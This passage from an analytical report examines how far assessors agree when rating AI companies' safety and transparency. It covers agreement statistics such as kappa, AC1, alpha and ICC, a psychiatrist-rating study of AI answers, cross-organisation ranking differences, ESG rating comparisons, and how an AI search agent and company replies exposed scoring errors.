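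AC1 looks like the sensible choice here, though I would not want it to be the only agreement statistic published with a rating. Kappa's poor result is not purely an artefact, because the two assessors awarded ten points between them and agreed on none of them.

 

AC1 also counts lopsided scores as evidence that the assessors rarely guessed, but an assessor who gives a 0 whenever a document is unclear would produce lopsided scores too. The best remedy is to publish the whole table of four counts, which takes up little room and lets readers see agreement on yes and on no separately.

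Kappa can also mislead in the opposite direction. Xie (2013) lists a long-running complaint that kappa can be higher when two assessors award points at different rates. Suppose two assessors score 100 items, agreeing on 30 yeses and 30 noes and disagreeing on the other 40. If the disagreements split evenly, each assessor says yes 50 times, chance agreement (Pe) is 0.50, and kappa is 0.20. If the same assessor is more lenient in all 40 disagreements, that assessor says yes 70 times and the other 30 times. This consistent difference in severity lowers Pe to 0.42 and raises kappa to 0.31, although the assessors still agree on only 60 items.

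The usual verbal labels are therefore a poor guide to agreement. Many researchers use a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones are "almost perfect". The transparency index team used it to describe its agreement of 0.67 as substantial. The cut-offs are conventions, not based on evidence about AI companies or published rankings. On this scale, the 100 items above show "poor" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Agreement in all three editions of the transparency index counts as substantial, even though the share of disputed pairs fell by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025.

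### Scales with several steps, and missing grades

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. That suits a yes-or-no indicator, but on SaferAI's scale a dispute between 25% and 50% is much less serious than one between 25% and 75%. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended the coefficient to give partial credit for near misses. One way to write it is

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed gap) / (average gap expected by chance).

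The table gives invented results for two pairs of assessors. Each assessor scored 100 entries: 30 at 25%, 40 at 50% and 30 at 75%.

| | Pair with near misses | Pair with wide misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 60 | 60 |
| One step apart | 40 | 0 |
| Two steps apart | 0 | 40 |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.52 | 0.05 |

If the assessors scored at random at these rates, their scores would differ by 0.84 steps on average. The near-miss pair differed by 0.40 steps and the wide-miss pair by 0.80, so the wide-miss pair agreed only slightly better than chance.

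Whoever measures agreement still has to decide how much more a large gap between scores should count than a small one. Squaring the gaps, as researchers often do to penalise large ones, changes the results to 0.67 and −0.33. For SaferAI, they must also choose between counting steps and measuring percentage points, because the steps are uneven: 0% and 10% are one step apart, and so are 50% and 75%. Percentage points make more sense, since they are used to calculate a company's total.

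Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic*, found by simulation that weighted kappa also needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of steps in the scale. Twelve companies on a single criterion are too few even for the shortest scale. SaferAI could pool criteria to get enough cases, but a pooled figure would not show which criteria cause the disagreement.

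Panels such as the Future of Life Institute's bring a further complication, because not everyone grades everything. Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, copes with any number of assessors and with gaps in the data:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average squared difference between grades for the same company, and De is the average squared difference between any two grades in the whole set. Here is an invented panel of three reviewers, with grades in points.

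| Company | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 3 | none |
| X | 2 | none | 1 |
| Y | none | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The reviewers of W and Y agree exactly. The two grades for X differ by 1, and the three pairs of grades for Z have squared differences of 1, 1 and 0, which average ⅔. Weighting each company by its number of grades gives Do = (2 × 1 + 3 × ⅔) / 9 = 0.44. Across all 36 possible pairs of the nine grades, the average squared difference is 2.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.44 / 2.5 = 0.82.

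A company with only one grade is left out of the calculation because there is no other grade to compare. Alpha also does not account for why a grade is missing. If reviewers skip the companies they find hardest to judge, the remaining grades will overstate the panel's agreement.

### How reliable a panel's average is

The Future of Life Institute's index gives readers an average of the assessors' grades, and pairwise agreement does not show how reliable that average is. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between companies. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews the ICC alongside kappa and measures derived from it.

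It has two common versions. Let C be the variance between companies, R the variance between reviewers' levels of severity, and E whatever variance is left over. Then

consistency ICC = C / (C + E)

absolute-agreement ICC = C / (C + R + E).

If one reviewer gives three companies a B, a C and a D, and another gives them a C, a D and an F, they rank the companies identically but differ by one letter grade on each. In grade points, the variance between companies is 1, the variance between reviewers is 0.5 and the residual variance is 0. The consistency intraclass correlation (ICC) is therefore 1, while the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67. "Consistency" has a narrower meaning here than the principle that similar evidence should get similar scores, which these two reviewers violate.

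The relevant version of the ICC depends on how readers use the grades. If every reviewer grades every company in a domain, a harsh reviewer lowers all the companies equally, so a high consistency ICC is enough to support the ranking. Readers also need absolute agreement to conclude that a company deserves a C+ or has slipped since the last edition, or to compare domains that different people graded.

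Averaging makes a panel more reliable than any of its members, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. For k reviewers whose individual grades have an ICC of r,

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

An ICC of 0.3 means that 30% of the variance in single grades comes from differences between the companies and 70% is noise. Averaging seven reviewers' grades keeps the company variance at 30 units and divides the noise by seven, from 70 units to 10. The reliability of the average is then 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75. It is 0.68 with five reviewers and 0.86 with fourteen, so adding seven reviewers to a panel of seven increases reliability much less than the first seven did.

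An individual ICC of 0.3 is low, but averaging the scores of seven such reviewers can give a fairly reliable result. The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers do not all grade every domain, however, so the average for a given domain may be less reliable. Averaging also reduces noise this much only if the reviewers' errors are uncorrelated.

The ICC has a weakness similar to kappa's problem with rare scores, because it depends on how much the companies differ. Suppose the noise in a single grade has a variance of 0.3. If the companies' true grades have a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.63. For a few leading companies whose true grades have a variance of 0.05, the ICC is 0.05 / 0.35 = 0.14, even though the reviewers are just as noisy. A panel can therefore distinguish the best company from the worst quite reliably but be nearly useless for ranking the top three.

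### From disputed items to uncertain totals

Most readers want to know whether one company really did better than another. None of these coefficients shows that directly, so the disagreements have to be converted into points.

Disputes between the two scorers in the 2025 transparency index averaged 10.6 per company (138 in total), and each was worth one point. The scorers' totals for a company could therefore have differed by at most 10.6 points on average, if the same scorer had been more generous in every dispute. If the more generous scorer varied at random from one dispute to the next, many of the differences would have cancelled out, and the totals would typically have differed by about 3.3 points, the square root of 10.6.

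The gap between two companies' scores depends on the disputes about both, about 21 in all. If the directions of those disputes were random, two people scoring alone would typically have differed by the square root of 21, or 4.6 points, on the gap. A scorer who was more generous throughout would have raised both companies' totals and hardly changed the gap, but only if the same two people scored both companies.

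Several gaps in the ranking are smaller than the typical difference between scorers. Aigazine lists scores of 41 for Google, 39 for Amazon, 35 for OpenAI, 32 for DeepSeek and 31 for Meta. Different scorers could easily have put these companies in another order. Anthropic's 5-point lead over Google is about the size of the typical difference.

The broad groups are more secure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) sorts the companies into three clusters, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. AI21 Labs, the lowest in the top cluster, scored 20 points higher than Anthropic, the highest in the middle one. Alibaba, the lowest in the middle cluster, scored 8 points higher than Mistral. Random disagreement would rarely close even the 8-point gap.

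These calculations measure agreement between first-round scores. The published totals should depend somewhat less on who did the scoring, because reconciliation corrects disagreements that arose when a scorer overlooked a document. However, another pair of scorers might still have resolved disagreements about wording differently.

The conversion also works for weighted scales. Each disagreement moves the total by its size multiplied by the criterion's weight. Suppose two assessors using SaferAI's 65 criteria, with equal weights for simplicity, were 25 points apart on 20 of them. Each disagreement would move the total by 25 / 65, or 0.38 points. The two totals would differ by 7.7 points if one assessor always scored higher, and typically by 1.7 points if the direction was random. The 20 disagreements are an assumption, but both differences are larger than Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI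 in SaferAI's ratings.

When a panel's grades are averaged, agreement is measured by the spread of individual grades instead of the number of disputes. If five reviewers grade each domain, and their grades for a company have a standard deviation of 0.7 grade points after adjusting for each reviewer's general strictness, the domain average has a standard error of 0.7 / √5 = 0.31. The standard error for the average of six domains is 0.31 / √6 = 0.13. For the gap between two companies it is 0.18, far more than the 0.07 points or less that separated some companies in the Future of Life Institute's last two editions. The institute could publish the actual standard deviation, to replace the assumed 0.7, without revealing any reviewer's grades.

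A company's total can also change for reasons other than disagreement between scorers. In the 2025 transparency index, AI21 Labs gained 19 points during its exchange with Wan and colleagues, almost as much as its final lead over Anthropic.

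## How far assessors and rating organisations agree

The transparency index's agreement figures cover only yes-or-no indicators about disclosure. Most safety ratings require harder judgments, such as whether a safeguard is adequate or a plan is credible. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute publish no agreement figures for these judgments. The closest evidence comes from experts who judged AI models instead of companies, and from comparing the ratings with one another.

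### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to messages from fictional people in distress. The researchers wrote 90 messages about problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered every message, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written which answer.

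Each psychiatrist scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, for 8,640 scores in all. The factors were severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical next steps, and boundaries, meaning how clearly the answer conveys the limits of what an AI can offer. A rubric described every step of every scale. Before they began, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales together, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences.

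Agreement was still poor. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist and for the average of all three, along with Krippendorff's alpha. Jafari and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
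| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

A larger panel would help much more on some factors than on others. With seven psychiatrists like these, the reliability of their average rating would be about 0.75 for active listening but only 0.40 for boundaries.

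Despite these figures, the psychiatrists' scores were on average only about half a point from the mean of the three, slightly more than if two psychiatrists had given a 4 and the other a 3. An ICC also falls when the items differ little in quality, and that may have happened here, because the answers all came from capable models.

The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries may mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, as Jafari and colleagues interpret it, but it could also result from some psychiatrists consistently scoring lower than others. If one assessor gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, their scores for the same answer always differ by two points, while about half of all possible pairs of scores match because they come from the same assessor. Alpha is then about −1, even though the two assessors never disagree about which of two answers is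 better.

When scoring boundaries, the strictest psychiatrist, C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 and averaged 2.13. The most lenient, A, gave scores of 3, 4 and 5 and averaged 3.82. C's scores therefore lowered nearly every answer's average by a similar amount and had little effect on the ranking. They would matter much more if somebody used the average to decide whether an answer was good enough.

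Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest where mistakes would be most dangerous. On a five-point scale, the average deviation was 0.602 points for answers that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for those that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points.

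### Where the psychiatrists' differences came from

In interviews after the scoring, each psychiatrist described a different idea of a good answer. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient with answers that were safe but limited. B worried that a safe answer that was cold or generic would make people close the chat and not try again. C emphasised that the same words may suit one cultural community and be wrong for another.

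A and C had a more specific disagreement about boundaries. C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few answers did. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are defensible, and the rubric evidently allowed both.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have solved the problem. They argue that the psychiatrists understood the task but disagreed about values, that agreement would have required one of them to give up a clinical philosophy, and that there is no correct answer for discussion to uncover. They also worry that longer training would produce conformity instead of independent judgment.

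This seems right about the general differences in outlook, but less convincing about boundaries. A rule that only an explicit reminder earns a 4 or 5 would probably have removed much of that gap, and A could have applied it without agreeing with it. Wang, Huang and colleagues settled similar disputes about the White House commitments by writing more specific criteria. Such a rule makes scores more consistent, but someone still has to decide whether it is a good rule, and the psychiatrists' agreement in applying it would not show that it is.

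Other parts of the interpretation are less certain. C gave the highest scores on the two harm factors, averaging 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most danger, but elsewhere they describe 5 as the best score on every factor, which would mean that C saw the least. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so we don't know how consistent their own scores would be if they repeated the ratings a month later. Some of the apparent disagreement between psychiatrists may come from this inconsistency.

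### How far this carries over to ratings of companies

Scoring a company's framework is in some respects easier than the psychiatrists' task of rating answers. An assessor can look in the framework for a commitment to outside audits, and a colleague can check the passage. The psychiatrists had to imagine who would read an answer and what that person would do next, and two raters might imagine different people.

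Companies also probably differ more than the 360 answers did, which should raise the ICC. The psychiatrists' pooled ICC of 0.27 is therefore a poor estimate for the Future of Life Institute's panel.

The resemblance is closest for broad judgments. A reviewer who grades a company's strategy for controlling very capable AI has to predict consequences that nobody can yet observe, much as the psychiatrists did. The institute's panel also includes machine-learning professors and governance specialists, who may differ in outlook at least as much as three psychiatrists trained in the United States. The study shows that experts can disagree on such questions even with a detailed rubric and a joint training session, but it had only three raters and one set of answers, so it cannot show how often this happens.

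Developers of AI safety benchmarks disagree about whether low agreement between raters is a problem. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of these benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts for measuring how safely a model behaves, between November 2025 and January 2026. One called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity" and wanted the field to work harder on it. Another, who works on mental health, had used repeated group discussions and several rounds of scoring to raise agreement among expert annotators. A third thought safety was inherently subjective, since stereotypes differ between parts of the world, and that a benchmark should represent the range of opinions instead of forcing one.

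Five people recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts cannot show which opinion is more common. Each opinion is also plausible for different items. If two assessors disagree about whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy, one of them has made a mistake. But they might instead disagree about whether silence on retaliation should count against the company, and then averaging their scores or training them to agree would hide a choice that readers might want to know about.

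An organisation can also improve its agreement figures by avoiding hard questions. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks in which developers disclosed uncertainty about how to label items in 94% of cases, and often set a minimum level of agreement to exclude borderline items. A rating organisation that did the same would probably drop its indicators on long-term strategy first and keep those that check whether a document exists.

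### Meta and Google DeepMind in three ratings

Comparing organisations is a tougher test of agreement because their assessors share neither a rubric nor an employer. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rank the five companies they both cover (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) in a fairly similar order. Nine of the ten possible pairs of companies are in the same order in Stelling and colleagues' totals as in the institute's July 2026 scores.

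The exception is Meta and Google DeepMind, to which Stelling and colleagues gave almost the same score, 21% and 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 panel also put Google DeepMind well ahead, by 1.76 to 1.06. Its lead was 2.08 to 1.10 in the December 2025 edition and 2.01 to 1.32 in July 2026.

Stelling and colleagues argue that the ratings complement one another because they measure different things. SaferAI scores explicit commitments in frameworks, while other ratings also consider safety research and the reports that companies publish about individual models. Meta has strengths on SaferAI's measure. It describes concrete scenarios in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and it got 41% for this kind of risk modelling, the highest score of the twelve companies. It also makes more detailed commitments to monitor models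 after release, while Google DeepMind's framework relies more on optional wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

The category scores in AI Lab Watch fit this explanation. In a July 2025 version, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% and Meta 0% for planning for the early arrival of dangerous capabilities, and 13% and 0% for sharing information about risks. Much of this lies outside what SaferAI scores. However, Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls", and wrote in the scorecard's announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, "I don't feel great about the numbers". The difference between 5% and 20% is therefore not a precise measure.

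SaferAI's own ratings also suggest that a company's rank depends partly on what is assessed. Google DeepMind came second in the first ratings, in October 2024, which also covered how companies test their models for flaws, according to TIME. By July 2025 it had fallen to fourth, with 20% to Meta's 22%. Meta had published its framework in the meantime, so the change of scope was probably not the only cause.

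A better test is a case where two organisations score the same thing. The Future of Life Institute's domain on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but the institute's own reviewers do the grading. If the organisations differed only in what they measure, Meta should come out level or slightly ahead in this domain. The table shows the institute's July 2026 grades.

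| Domain | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | C | D− |
| Safety frameworks | C | C− |
| Existential safety | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | C− | D+ |
| Information sharing | B− | D+ |

A difference in scope seems to explain a lot, but it cannot explain everything, because Google DeepMind is ahead even on frameworks. The gap on frameworks is a single step, the smallest of the six in grade points, while the gaps on current harms and information sharing are more than a full letter grade. Because each letter covers a range of averages, the gap on frameworks could be between almost nothing and about 0.6 points.

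### Different documents, or different weights

The two organisations may not have graded the same documents. Stelling and colleagues finished before February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that they had scored. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, and reports that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their commitments to pause development. If Meta weakened its policy on pausing, which had earned SaferAI's highest score, the institute's panel could have graded it lower without disagreeing with SaferAI. Comparing the panel's grades with the scores from SaferAI's July 2026 update would be fairer.

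The organisations' written comments also agree more than their rankings do. The institute's reviewers praised Meta's "strong threat modeling", as SaferAI had. They credited Google DeepMind for matching security measures to levels of risk, but criticised its unclear decision-making authority and lack of audits. SaferAI had given the company only 11% for governance.

Different weights could also explain the reversal. On SaferAI's scores, Google DeepMind overtakes Meta if risk treatment makes up more than about 34% of the total and the other dimensions split the rest equally. The institute's reviewers choose their own weights, and some may have given safeguards that much weight.

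SaferAI's ranking is also sensitive to changes in its own scores. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) includes SaferAI's governance scores from July 2025, when Google DeepMind had 16% and Meta 15%. In Stelling and colleagues' later ratings, Meta still had 15% but Google DeepMind had fallen to 11%. If Google DeepMind had kept its 16% and nothing else had differed, its total would have been 21.5%, just above Meta's 21.25%. Meta's one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that SaferAI and the institute disagree about the frameworks.

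### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have faced the same problem on a much larger scale with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six firms' ESG ratings of 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, and Krippendorff's alpha for all six was 0.55. Credit ratings, by contrast, correlate at about 0.99, partly because the probability of default is a much clearer concept than good corporate behaviour.

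Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts. Scope disagreement arises when one rater covers a topic and another does not, measurement disagreement when raters score the same topic differently, and weight disagreement when they give it different importance. To separate these, the researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and corruption, and calculated each rater's average score for every company in each category. They then estimated the weight each rater gave each category by finding the weights that best reproduced that rater's published ratings.

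In this invented example of the method, two organisations rate the same AI company on a scale where 0 represents an average company. Weights are in brackets.

| | Framework | External testing | Safety research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation P | +1.0 (0.5) | +0.5 (0.5) | not covered | +0.75 |
| Organisation Q | 0.0 (0.4) | +0.5 (0.2) | −1.0 (0.4) | −0.30 |

The totals differ by 1.05. Only Q covers safety research, which lowers its total by 0.40, so scope accounts for 0.40 of the difference.

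Giving both organisations the same weights on the two topics they share isolates the effect of measurement. If those weights are the midpoints, 0.45 and 0.35, measurement accounts for 1.0 × 0.45 = 0.45, because the organisations differ by 1.0 on the framework and agree about external testing. The remaining 0.20 comes from weight. Berg and colleagues estimated the shared weights statistically instead of taking midpoints, and measured how much each part contributed to the variation in the differences across all 924 companies.

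On average, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%. Under an alternative method, scope contributed as much as measurement, so the exact split is uncertain, but weight remained minor. Agreeing on weights would therefore rarely bring two very different ratings together, though weights can still matter in a close ranking, as they do for Meta and Google DeepMind.

Pairs of ratings vary widely around these averages. For KLD and MSCI, two ratings from the same provider that probably use similar data, scope contributed 81% and measurement 17%. For Moody's and Refinitiv, measurement contributed 79%. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI probably differ mostly in scope, but AI safety ratings share only about five companies, too few to repeat the calculation.

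Raters measure even some basic facts differently. Their scores for whether the same person chairs a company's board and runs the company, which should be easy to establish, correlated at only 0.59. On lobbying, the scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's were negatively correlated.

The raters also disagreed more on individual topics than on broader scores. The average correlation was 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, but 0.53 for the overall environmental score, because some of the differences cancelled out. If AI safety ratings behave similarly, a company has more reason to question a low score on one criterion than a low total.

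Berg and colleagues also found what they call a rater effect, in which a rater's general opinion of a company influences the scores it gives that company on separate topics. The company being scored explained 22% of the variation in category scores, and the combination of company and rater explained 38%. When the researchers also accounted for how each company did in each category, the rater still explained another 15 percentage points.

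One possible cause is that ESG analysts specialise in companies, so an analyst who thinks well of a company may give it the benefit of the doubt on everything. SaferAI divides the work by dimension, which offers some protection, but one researcher scored three of the four and could have carried an impression of Meta or Google DeepMind from one to the next. The institute's reviewers can do the same if they grade several domains.

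Such ratings can be useful even when agreement is low. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores contain useful information about stock returns despite the noise. They oppose making all raters use one standard, because that would entrench an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate.

### What internal review can change

Review within one organisation does little to reduce differences between organisations in the scope and weights of their ratings. SaferAI's reviewers can check whether a colleague scored Meta's framework correctly, but it is not their job to add safety research to the rating or adopt another organisation's weights. If AI safety ratings disagreed for the same reasons as ESG ratings do on average, these differences would account for 44% of the disagreement.

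Review can affect only some of the remaining 56%, because measurement in Berg and colleagues' scheme includes the choice of indicator as well as mistakes in scoring it. Suppose one organisation judges external testing by what a company promises in its framework, and another counts the tests that outsiders carried out. Both could score without error and still disagree about a company that promised much more testing than took place. A colleague can catch an overlooked passage, a misapplied rubric or an unusually harsh score, but is unlikely to correct a general opinion of a company that the whole team shares.

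Better review could even widen the gap between two organisations' scores. Suppose one organisation's rubric, read carefully, supports a score of 25% for a company and another's supports 75%, but hurried assessors give 40% and 60%. If reviewers at both organisations correct the mistakes, each score will match its rubric more closely, and the gap will grow from 20 points to 50.

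## What a second look at scores catches and misses

Assessors can correct a score only if something alerts them that it is wrong. The alert is usually a colleague's different score, but it can also be an email from the company, a total that does not add up, or a complaint after publication. Each of these exposes some kinds of error and misses others.

### Kinds of scoring error

| Error | Example | What is most likely to expose it |
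|---|---|---|
| Overlooked evidence | A company gives the size of its training data in a paper the assessor never opened | A separate search, or the company's reply |
| Misread rubric | An indicator requires the five largest data sources, and the assessor gives the point for a general description | A second assessor who scores separately |
| Uneven standards | The assessor accepts a vague answer from one company and rejects a similar one from another | Reading every company's answer to one indicator side by side |
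| Outdated document | The assessor relies on a policy that the company has since replaced | Checking dates and versions before publication |
| Clerical slip | Someone copies a total from an earlier draft | Recalculating the totals |
| Fault in the rubric | The assessor correctly gives a point for a disclosure that is no use to anyone | Complaints about the rule from companies or critics |

Most of the disputes Stanford CRFM recorded in 2023 came from the first two kinds of error in the table. Other kinds may be more common, because an error leads to a dispute only when it makes the scorers disagree. If both scorers miss the same paper or accept the same vague answer, nothing alerts them to the error.

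Outdated documents can mislead both scorers. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Wan and colleagues report that neither company disclosed this information for its newer model in 2025. Two scorers who both relied on the 2024 reports would have wrongly agreed that the companies had disclosed it.

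Clerical slips can happen after the scoring is over. In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's 2025 score as 43 and Meta's as 28, but elsewhere they give 46 and 31. The higher figures are right, because the thirteen scores produce the published average of 40.69 only with 46 and 31. With the lower figures, the average would be 40.23. The passage with the lower figures also ranks Meta eighth, although the final scores put it ninth, behind DeepSeek. The lower figures may be left over from an earlier round of scoring. A reviewer who knows nothing about AI can find such slips by redoing the arithmetic.

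Faults in the rubric are the hardest for scorers to notice, because a scorer can apply a bad rule correctly. The old indicator on capabilities, for example, was so loose that it gave a point even for a description as broad as "text generation". Two scorers could have agreed on that point for every company in both earlier editions.

### What agreement leaves behind

The agreement rate gives a rough idea of how many errors two scorers would share by chance. Suppose the two scorers in 2023 were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes. If they agreed on 85.2% of yes-or-no scores, each would be wrong about 8% of the time. Both would then be wrong on about 0.65% of scores (0.08 × 0.08), or six or seven out of 1,000. The same calculation for 2025 gives about four out of 1,300.

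The assumption is too generous because some company documents are hard for anyone to interpret, and two colleagues who work from the same definitions will tend to misread them in the same way. A better estimate has to come from someone or something outside the pair.

### A search agent checks the team's search

Wan and colleagues did such a check in 2025, though only on the search for evidence. For the six companies without reports of their own, team members searched the companies' websites, code repositories, technical papers and regulatory filings for each of the 100 indicators. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 did the same search. It could run up to ten web searches per indicator, only on the companies' own sites, and could open PDFs. Team members then compared the results and marked whether the agent or the team had found more relevant information for each indicator.

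The agent found relevant information that the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the team found information that the agent had missed on an average of 8.

| Part of the index | Indicators | Team found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model | 34 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The model itself | 30 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Distribution and use | 36 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
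| Whole index | 100 | 8.0 | 13.0 |

The team did better on data and computing power. Wan and colleagues think this is because that information is usually deep inside a few long documents that someone has to read and understand. Information about distribution and use is scattered over many web pages, where the agent's persistent searching helped.

Double scoring would probably not have exposed these gaps. In 2023 each scorer recorded the web pages behind a score, so a document that only one of them had opened could lead to a dispute. In 2025 both scorers judged the evidence in the same report on each company. If the report left something out, neither scorer had it, and they could agree on a 0 that the company did not deserve.

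The team compared the agent's finds with its own before scoring and added the relevant ones to the reports, so the agent's 13 finds per company were not 13 wrong scores. Some finds only added detail to what the team already had, and others were not enough for a point. For Alibaba, the agent found extra information on 14 indicators about distribution and use, but the company earned at most 12 points in that whole part of the index, so at least two of the 14 earned nothing.

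The agent also returned false positives, material that looked relevant but was not. Wan and colleagues do not report how many, but the indicator on deleting users' data shows how they can arise. It requires a company to disclose whether and how it removes a user's data from its training data on request. Alibaba's and xAI's privacy policies leave this out, but a search for "data deletion policy" would find them, and a hurried assessor might give the point. The team's errors were mostly omissions. The agent wrote more than the team did, which gave it more room for false positives, and rejecting them often took expert knowledge.

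The overlap between two incomplete searches can also give an estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. Suppose the team and the agent both found the evidence on 20 indicators for some company, in addition to the 8 that only the team found and the 13 that only the agent found. The agent then found 20 of the team's 28, or 71%. If it also found 71% of what the team missed, the team missed about 18 in total. The agent found 13 of those, so both missed about 5. The figure of 20 is an assumption because Wan and colleagues do not report the overlap. The estimate of 5 is probably too low, because badly labelled documents are hard for both people and software to find.

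Gaps in the evidence affect the ranking more if they are larger for some companies than others. The whole team is based in the United States, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that English searches may miss material from Chinese companies, so a Chinese speaker did an extra round of searching for Alibaba and DeepSeek. Alibaba was the only company for which the agent did no better than the team, with each doing better on 16 indicators. The extra round may have helped the team, but a result for one company is weak evidence.

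### What companies' replies correct

The companies' replies to their scores are another outside check. In 2023, all ten companies replied, and eight contested some of their scores. These eight contested 70 scores in total and gained 10 points, so about one objection in seven succeeded if no scores went down.

Because only public information counted that year, all ten points were corrections. That is already more than the six or seven errors that two scorers would have shared if their mistakes were unrelated, although some of the ten may have been disputes that the scorers had settled the wrong way. Many of the other objections came from misunderstanding an indicator or the reasons for a score, but Stanford CRFM used them to improve its definitions and written justifications.

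The later figures are larger but measure different things.

| Edition | What companies did, on average | Effect on score | What the effect includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Eight companies contested 8.75 scores each | +1.25 | Corrections only |
| 2024 | Fourteen companies gave new information on 16.6 indicators each | +14.2 | New disclosure only, in first reports as well as replies |
| 2025 | Companies clarified, corrected or updated 18.9 indicators each | +9.71 | Corrections and new disclosure together |

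Wan and colleagues do not say how much of the 9.71-point rise came from corrected errors and how much from new disclosure. If the scorers' errors were about as common as in 2023, corrections would account for only one or two points. That is a guess, because most of the indicators had changed and seven companies had supplied their own evidence from the start. But a rise of about ten points does not mean that the researchers made ten mistakes per company.

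GPT-4 offers a small test of how stable the earlier scores were, because the same research group scored it on the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI wrote its own report the second time and had good reason to point out anything the researchers had missed. GPT-4's score rose by one point, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the only change in its disclosures concerned the detection of machine-generated content. This suggests that the researchers had missed little about GPT-4 in 2023, or at least little that OpenAI could find. But they already knew their earlier scores, so the second round was not a fresh test of their judgment.

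AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 model scored 25 in 2023, and the company did not contest the score. The same model scored 75 in 2024. Roughly half of the 75 points came from new disclosures, so about 37 came from information that was already public when the 2024 round began. AI21 Labs may have published some of that information between the two editions, but the 2023 scorers may also have missed some of it.

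### The errors nobody contests

Because companies contest only the scores that are too low, their corrections can make totals less accurate. Suppose two companies both deserve 40 points. Each gets five points by mistake and loses five others by mistake, so both totals are still 40. The first company replies and wins back three of its lost points, and the second does not reply. The first company's individual scores are now off by seven points in all instead of ten, but its total is 43, which is three points too high and puts it ahead of a company that deserves the same score.

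The scorers' own habits also tended to raise scores. In the first two editions, they usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed to deserve half a point, and they often gave companies the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* acknowledges that some scores may therefore be higher than the documents justify. Deliberate leniency can still be fair if it applies to every company, but companies' replies can only make the scoring more lenient.

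Replying also takes work, and companies that did more of that work scored higher. In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to information that outsiders would have found difficult or impossible to get, such as how a company organises its staff. But less open companies may also be less willing to write reports.

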